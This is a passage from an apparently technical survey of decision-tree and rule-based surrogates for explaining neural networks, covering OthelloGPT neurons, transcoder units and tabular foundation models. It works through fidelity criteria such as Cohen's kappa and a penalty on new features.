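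Only 7% of the disagreements occurred close to a collision, and Farooq and Iqbal say this is why the safety results carried over so well. Whether 7% is low depends on how often drones are that close to a collision. If such states made up 1% of the total, the tree and the network would disagree in about 15% of them.

### Trees for single units of a transformer

One can fit trees to parts of a language model instead of imitating the whole model. Researchers have tried this on OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. They can use the rules of the game to choose features for the trees. The 2024 paper *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* matched single neurons to patterns of pieces that make a move legal, but it did not fit trees. It reports 610 neurons that detect such patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

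In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a tree of depth four to each neuron. The trees could use 320 yes-or-no features: whether each square is empty, "mine" or "theirs", which square was just played, and which pieces the last move flipped. In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The remaining neurons may not follow rules of this kind, or their rules may be too long for the trees, since a branch with four tests can't express a condition on five squares.

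They also tested the trees by replacing the well-explained neurons in whole layers with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the same neurons made its predictions much worse, so the trees had preserved at least part of what those neurons contributed.

In a second, more specific test, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They then switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first pattern. On the 48 squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern, compared with 8% of positions with only the second. The trees had identified relevant neurons, but in most positions the network could still recognise the move without them.

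A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe with one rule. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) therefore first trained a transcoder to replace part of a layer. A transcoder has many units, but only a few are active at a time. Zhang used a six-layer transformer trained on a smaller board and fitted trees to the transcoder's units using about 700 board features. The trees reached an F1 score above 0.99 for 58.1% of the units analysed in the first layer but only 1.8% in the last.

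These scores may overstate how well the trees predict activations in ordinary play, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with the unit active and inactive. Suppose a tree classifies 99% of each kind correctly, which gives an F1 score of 0.99 on this balanced sample. First-layer units that ever activate do so in about 2.5% of positions on average. At that rate, more than a quarter of the tree's "active" predictions would be wrong, and its F1 score would be 0.83.

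Zhang concludes that missing features limit the trees more than the simplicity of a single tree does. To test this, Zhang compared each tree with a random forest using the same features. For transcoder units, only the forest reached an F1 score above 0.9 in 13.3% of cases, and neither model did in 13.1%, which doesn't favour either explanation. For sparse autoencoders, which split up the information passed between layers, the figures were 7.7% and 20.0%, which better support the conclusion. Even when both models fail, the features may be sufficient, because forests also have trouble with features that matter only in combination.

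Zhang's interventions had large effects. In one position, swapping the activations of the units for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18" raised the probability of a move that is legal only after 18 from 0.05% to 14.1%. But all six interventions used the same game, so they show that some units work as described, not how many do.

Ordinary language lacks the exact rules that Othello provides for building features. *LAMP* (2025) takes its features from a large language model's own explanations and fits a linear surrogate near each input. A tree could use the same features, but it would be misleading if the model's stated reasons were not its real ones.

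### Four criteria for a faithful surrogate

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set a stricter standard than agreement alone. They studied transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training. Their surrogates are simple rules, not trees, but one could apply the same criteria to a tree:

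- Its predicted probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
- Its predicted classes agree with the model's with a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8.
- It still holds after an intervention on the model that preserves only the components named in the rule.

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

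The tree of depth three from an earlier section agreed with a model of people's incomes 92.1% of the time. If both predict the lower income for three quarters of people, they would agree 62.5% of the time by chance, so κ is 0.79 and the tree narrowly fails.

The three models have similar accuracy but needed different rules. For TabPFNv2, the best rule was a vote among the labelled examples, weighted by the model's attention to each in one late layer. It met all four criteria on 40 of 49 datasets. For TabICLv2, the rule averaged the model's internal representations of each class and chose the class whose average was nearest, which succeeded on 43. No simple rule reproduced the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers.

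For a third model, Mitra, the weighted vote was again the closest of the simple rules. Biloš and colleagues say it does not fully meet their standard because its average accuracy was 4.5 points below Mitra's. Yet their results show a larger average gap, 5.0 points, for the vote on TabPFNv2. This average is consistent with the 40 successes only if the gap averaged at least 14 points on the other nine datasets.

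The interventions gave clearer evidence. Making TabPFNv2's late layer attend equally to every example lowered the model's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about what always guessing the most common class would achieve. This shows that the model needs the attention pattern, though it may need other parts as well. Applying TabPFNv2's rule to TabICLv2 lowered accuracy by 40 points, so a surrogate that suits one model can fail on another that is just as accurate.

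All four criteria can still miss a rare group. The tree described earlier, which ignored a rare flag on loan applications, agreed with its network 99% of the time, which gives a κ of 0.98. The correlation is equally high, and the two accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. Disabling the part of the network that handles the flag would make the network match the tree exactly.

### What a penalty on new features would add

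None of the studies in this section used a new-feature penalty. The penalty seems most useful for agents like the drones, whose trees are deep and use overlapping numerical features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of targets nearby. A branch with 15 tests can use up to 15 features, and the penalty would favor testing the same distance at several thresholds instead. As usual with correlated features, the tree could still reuse a feature the network doesn't depend on.

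VIPER's weights would work well with the penalty because they give more influence to states where mistakes lose a lot of reward, so a new feature that prevents such mistakes is more likely to bring a gain above k. One could choose k by letting trees built with different values of k act and measuring the reward each earns. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) does something similar when it prunes distilled trees and records their performance after each step. To use a tree as an explanation, one would also have to measure its agreement with the network, since a tree can earn more reward than the network by acting differently.

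Using the penalty for Othello would first require counting features differently. All 320 features are yes-or-no, so a constant penalty wouldn't affect which one the tree chooses. But "E2 is mine", "E2 is theirs" and "E2 is empty" all describe one square. Singh and colleagues merge such tests after growing the tree, so that "not theirs" and "not empty" become "mine". If the penalty applied to each new square instead, a branch that had tested whether E2 is "theirs" could test whether it is empty without a further penalty.

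Even then, k would have to be small. Suppose a neuron is active only when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", and the squares are independent and equally likely to be in any of the three states. After the first correct test, the second has a scaled gain of only 0.25, although the third would then remove all the remaining impurity. With k = 0.27, as in one of the Boston Housing trees, the branch would end after one test. The tree would predict that the neuron is never active and be right 96% of the time. Its R² would be only 0.08, so the problem would be easier to detect if k were chosen by R² rather than by agreement.
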